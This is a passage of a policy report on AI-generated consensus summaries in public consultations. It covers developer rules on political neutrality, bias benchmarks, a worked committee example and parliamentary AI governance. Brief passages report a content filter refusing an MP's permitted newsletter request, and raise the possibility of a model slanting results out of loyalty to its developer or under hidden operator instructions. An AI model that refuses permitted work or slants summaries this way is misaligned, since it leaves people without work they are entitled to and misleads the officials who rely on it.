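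A Finnish experiment from spring 2026 with about 400 students may provide a more direct test. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes the design. It varies separately whether participants use AI to learn about a subject and whether they use it to combine their views, which could show at which stage AI goes from helping deliberation to replacing it.

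### AI that assists a discussion

Enríquez and colleagues make the fullest case for using AI without replacing deliberation. They argue that AI can help people at four stages: giving their views, reflecting on them, exchanging arguments and bringing the results together. A model could translate a contribution, explain a technical document or suggest a question that nobody has asked. The participants would still do the reasoning and reach the conclusions.

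They want AI to save time on finding and understanding information, but not on discussion. They think people need time to understand one another and change their minds, and that a faster process would prevent the change that makes deliberation valuable. Weinberg gives the example of a government that runs 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours to meet a deadline. The government gets a tidy report but skips the slower work of understanding people's reasons.

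Some experiments support this limited role. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a bot that added missing arguments to group chats. The bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. Enríquez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which suggested rewordings improved mutual understanding between political opponents without changing their policy views.

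Enríquez and colleagues accept that in-person discussion remains the gold standard, but argue that it cannot include a whole population and that well-designed online discussions can achieve comparable results. They also say that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and does not show that AI assistance already works reliably elsewhere.

Their most useful distinction is between discovering a consensus and generating one, which they say risks replacing human deliberation. Software discovers a consensus when it finds a statement by one participant that people on both sides already support, as Polis tries to do. It generates one when it writes a new statement for them.

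The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. DELiberationIO, a platform Pei helped develop, has an AI moderator that writes new consensus statements. This fits the paper's advice if participants spend the next round debating the statement, but if they just sign it, the AI's output has replaced their deliberation.

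## What is asked of the model and of the public body

Whether people debate an AI-written statement or just sign it depends partly on how developers train the model to handle disagreement and on what the public body requires of its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules they want their models to follow.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out rules for their behavior. Under these rules, people across the political spectrum should be able to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. By default, Claude should use neutral terms instead of loaded ones, avoid volunteering political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", it should try to represent several perspectives. It should also express neither more nor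 less confidence than it has, and avoid being deliberately vague. If Claude summarized a divided group as wanting a "balanced approach" to avoid describing the split, it would break the rule on vagueness.

The political rules are defaults that an operator, meaning a business or public body that builds a product on Claude, can change within limits. A contractor could therefore ask for summaries that emphasise one side, and the committee reading them might never see the instruction. Officials also need to know which model a tool uses, because Anthropic has specialised models that the document does not fully fit.

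Askell and Carlsmith accept that people will rely on AI for information they can't easily check, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. They consider this healthy only if people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. A committee can't meet that standard unless it knows roughly how often the AI summaries it uses are wrong.

OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it had reorganised its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values. Two of these are particularly relevant to consensus outputs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

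Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how far a model may go beyond a request. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but if it predicts that the user would change their mind on reflection, it shouldn't act as though they already had. Applied to an assembly, this principle would bar a model from presenting a predicted agreement as one the members have reached.

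In 2025 OpenAI also had a principle, "Seek the truth together", that models should not steer users and should be objective by default. Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier principle is probably still a fair guide to the company's aims. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases, which are common in summaries of contested consultations.

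Anthropic generally prefers training good judgment to relying on rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation, while OpenAI relies more on principles of action. Askell and Carlsmith concede that rules make violations easier to identify. This is an advantage for a public body, because a clerk can check whether a summary gives the number of opponents much more easily than whether the model showed good judgment.

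Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Publishing the documents is still useful because, as Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains, people can then tell which of a model's behaviours the company intended. An official who finds a slanted summary can point to the rule it breaks.

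Developers may also have an interest in the result. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers examining the company. Canada's AI consultation raised a similar problem, because the department used AI companies' models to sort the public's comments on how to support and regulate such companies. There is no evidence that this slanted the results, but the department could have tested for it by having people sort a sample of comments about regulation without seeing the models' labels.

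### How testers measure even-handedness

The usual test of political even-handedness gives a model matching requests from opposite sides of an issue. A model fails a pair if, for example, it writes three careful paragraphs in favour of a policy and three grudging sentences against it. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 political topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides alike in 97% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the responses, which could have favoured Anthropic's models, although Google's scored highest. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

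A model can score high on this test even if its individual answers are one-sided, because two equally one-sided essays can pass as an even-handed pair. A minister who asks one question receives only one of those essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers.

OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It measures several kinds of bias, including covering one side more fully and expressing political opinions as the model's own. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias, but most of the answers in that total had nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political answers could show bias under the same estimate. OpenAI also has a broader set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals*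 (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as measuring how well models follow the Spec as a whole.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Using human judges avoids having one model grade another, but it measures only how slanted an answer seems. People may see slant in an accurate answer because they are wrong about the facts, or miss it in an answer whose assumptions they share.

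These tests mainly concern what models write about politics from their own training. A model could pass them all and still leave the firefighters' warning out of a consultation summary. A public body could adapt the paired method by swapping the supporters and opponents in a set of test submissions. If the model reports "strong support" when seven in ten people support a measure, but "some concerns" when seven in ten oppose it, it treats the two sides differently.

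### Presenting a range of reasonable answers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) proposes that a model should sometimes present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. The paper calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. They asked 1,209 Americans how well models' answers to 60 questions represented their views, then grouped people with similar views:

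coverage = viewpoints whose holders feel represented / all viewpoints found

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented. These models are now old, but the measure's limitations apply to newer ones too. An answer that covers two of three viewpoints scores 0.67 whether the third is held by half the public or by five people. The score also depends on how finely the researchers divide opinion. If they count the firefighters' warning as part of general opposition to the speed limit, an answer can omit the warning and still get full coverage.

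Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the developer decides, a private company controls which answers a parliament's briefing can include. In March 2026, OpenAI gave a related reason for not training models to obey only instructions that OpenAI thinks are good for society. It said this would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If the public body decides, it can exclude its critics. A survey can show which views are common, but not whether they are right. Experts can judge the evidence on injuries, but they have no special authority over how much delay a town should accept to prevent an injury.

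Anthropic's rule that Claude should represent several perspectives where consensus is lacking raises a form of the same difficulty, because Claude has to judge whether there is a consensus before it knows how to answer. If it wrongly finds a consensus, it hides a real disagreement, and if it wrongly finds none, it presents settled evidence as one opinion among several. For example, pedestrians are less likely to die if a car hits them at 20 miles per hour than at 30, so a briefing that gave "both sides" would mislead the committee.

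A theme summary can avoid much of the problem by separating what people said from what the evidence shows. If 40 people claim in their submissions that impact speed makes no difference to injuries, the summary should report that 40 people made the claim, not that researchers disagree about it. The committee needs to know about the claim because it may have to answer those people, and it needs the evidence because the claim is false. But no study can settle how to weigh safety against delay, so a range of answers is appropriate on that question.

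### One request from a committee clerk

Suppose a clerk gives a model the 2,000 speed-limit submissions and types "Summarise what the submissions agree on". A fluent answer might be "The submissions broadly agree that a lower speed limit would make towns safer, provided that bus services are protected."

A fuller answer might read:

"No proposal has the support of all 2,000 submissions. Of these, 1,180 support the lower limit, and another 410 would accept it on conditions, mostly that buses keep to their timetables. A further 330 oppose it, usually because of delivery costs, and the position of 80 is unclear. Of the 1,180 supporters, 640 sent the same campaign letter. The most serious objection comes from five people, who warn that volunteer firefighters would take longer to reach their station. No submission includes a measurement of that delay, so its size is unknown. The submissions also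 cannot show the views of residents who did not write in."

Each figure would link to the submissions behind it. With these counts, the fluent answer leaves out the 330 opponents and makes a condition set by 410 people seem shared by everyone.

The clerk makes this mistake more likely by wording the request as if the submissions agree. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clerk could also avoid the mistake by asking where the submissions agree and where they differ.

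The fuller answer still involves judgments. Without the campaign letters, unconditional support falls from 59% of submissions to 40% (540 of 1,360). Both percentages are correct, and a committee should see both, because the people who sent the letter presumably meant it. Calling the firefighters' warning the "most serious" objection is also a judgment, since 66 times as many people oppose the limit. The model should give its reason, a possible risk to life, so that the clerk can disagree.

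The fuller answer is 105 words long and the fluent one is 19, a difference of about 20 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. Across 40 items in a committee's papers, the fuller answers would total 4,200 words rather than 760, and some members would stop reading. But a summary can be short without inventing a consensus. "Most submissions support a lower limit, but 330 of 2,000 oppose it and five warn of slower fire crews" is also 19 words long.

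The counts depend on labels given to every submission, and those labels may be wrong. Scottish reviewers typically needed 23 seconds per answer. At that rate, staff could read the five firefighter submissions in two minutes, but checking a random 200 labels would take about 77 minutes, and checking all 2,000 would take nearly 13 hours. Submissions of several pages would take far longer, because those reviewers were checking answers to set questions. A committee can reasonably decide that a minor inquiry doesn't justify the work, but it should then describe the counts as unchecked.

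### What parliaments ask of themselves

The most widely shared guidance for parliaments comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), whose guidelines cover strategy, governance, ethics and risk management. A companion brief advises parliaments to start with experiments in a safe setting, match their precautions to the risk, and keep a person involved. The IPU also offers a template policy for parliaments to adapt and describes possible uses, such as drafting amendments and engaging the public. A parliament that follows this advice still has to decide what that person must check, and human review tends to be weak on this point.

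Australia's Department of the Senate, which supports the upper house, publishes an AI transparency statement under a policy for the whole federal government. Public bodies are asked to explain in these statements why they use AI and how they monitor it. Outsiders can use such a statement to hold an institution to a general promise, but a senator can't use it to find out whether a model wrote a particular paragraph of a briefing. Chile's Chamber of Deputies comes closer to providing that information by requiring a colour-coded declaration on each document.

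Davies (2026), the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, gave senior officials from other parliaments an unusually frank account of the UK Parliament's experiments in April, in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*. Staff in the House of Lords have built a trial tool that summarises the written evidence sent to select committees, which is almost exactly what the clerk in the example wants. Davies writes that the tool has shown potential and will next be tested with committees, but gives no accuracy figures. The Commons is still looking for a suitable tool.

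Other projects ran into problems that had little to do with summary quality. Parliament paused the full rollout of Microsoft's Copilot because its use of document-sharing links might have exposed confidential material, including papers protected by parliamentary privilege. Copilot also blocks requests that resemble political advocacy, and this filter stopped an MP from using it to write a newsletter. Committee submissions are full of political advocacy, so the filter could plausibly interfere with summarising them too. Parliament still aims to have 1,000 active users by April 2027.

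All staff groups have received guidance on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, and the House of Commons Library has given its researchers more specific advice, for example on prompts. Members have separate guidance, which the IPU describes as advice for those who want to use AI safely.

Davies is most concerned about evaluation. The groups involved in a project often value its results differently and give different accounts of it afterwards. Parliament is therefore trying out eight questions that technical staff, users and a manager discuss together, starting with what problem they want to solve. The second is whether they need AI at all or could change the process instead. The Commons office that handles written questions shows why this is worth asking. It was receiving up to 500 a day, compared with about 300 historically, and developers spent months on tools to help. A new search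 function made duplicates easier to find, but the developers made less progress on automatic editing. The office eventually reduced the number of rules for written questions.

The eight questions are good preparation for running a project, covering deadlines, responsibilities, costs and what to do if the project fails. None is directly about how often an output is wrong or whose views it leaves out, although staff can bring in technical assessments when they discuss what to tell others about the project. A committee adopting the Lords tool would need to add questions on both.

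### Whether readers respond to labels and links

Disclosure helps people hold an institution to account, but evidence is mixed on whether it changes how readers judge a text. On the car-sales website, an AI label increased enquiries and reduced purchases. Warnings did not reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant or make people edit AI versions of their opinions more carefully. A label such as "AI-assisted" gives a committee member nothing specific to check. A statement such as "AI sorted the responses, and staff checked 200 of 2,000" would be more useful, though this needs testing.

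Links let readers check sources, but many won't. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People who saw an AI summary on a Google results page clicked a source link inside it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when no summary appeared. The searches that produced summaries may have been easier to answer, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%. Committee staff, unlike most people searching Google, have a professional reason to open a source. But a public body would be unwise to assume that anyone will check the links unless it assigns the job to a named person.

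### Five standards and how to check them

In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Noveck, director of the research centre GovLab, argues that AI has changed what limits public consultation. Governments are increasingly able to process what people tell them, but many officials have never learned to listen well. She proposes five standards for AI-assisted listening: fidelity, plurality, traceability, contestability and a clear connection to decisions. These standards are useful to a public body only if it can check whether it has met them.

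Fidelity to what people said is the easiest requirement to test. Staff can pick claims from the summary at random and compare each with the submissions. If they check 60 claims and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. If they check 300 and find none, it is probably below 1%. This check finds false claims but not omissions. To test for omissions, staff could copy the data, add ten invented submissions that raise an unusual objection, and see whether the objection appears in the summary of that copy.

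Plurality means preserving differences and disagreement. Staff could run the same model twice, once to list points of agreement and once to list points of dispute, and read the original texts wherever an issue appears on both lists. They could also show a sentence from the output to people on opposite sides and ask what it would allow the government to do. In Canada's consultation, the experts who disagreed about regulation would probably have given opposite accounts of "streamlined regulatory frameworks", showing that the shared wording hid their disagreement.

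Traceability should work in both directions, so that people can check a sentence against its source and can also follow a submission forward to the sentences that reflect it, to see whether anything was lost. A tool that labels every response can list those that support no sentence in the summary, and staff can read them first. The list will miss any response that the tool put under the wrong theme, so staff also need to read a random sample of the others.

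Contestability means that people can object to how a summary describes their views. A public body could publish the draft summary for two weeks, show respondents which themes it had assigned to their answers, and record how many people asked for corrections and how many it made. If hundreds complain and the text never changes, the right to object probably has little effect. However, the number of complaints does not measure accuracy, because an organised campaign will generate more of them than five people with concerns about a fire station.

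A consultation's connection to the decision is the hardest standard to check, because a minister can consider an argument carefully and still reject it. Noveck and colleagues warn that consultation without a link to action becomes "performative listening" and produces cynicism. vTaiwan's early practice of answering each point of consensus is a good model, and a public body could extend it to serious objections, which the law may already require it to consider. But the minister may decide before these answers are written, so dated drafts from before and after the consultation are better evidence. If the minister wrote down a preferred option before reading the summary, to guard against anchoring, outsiders could compare it with the final decision and ask which submissions explain any change.
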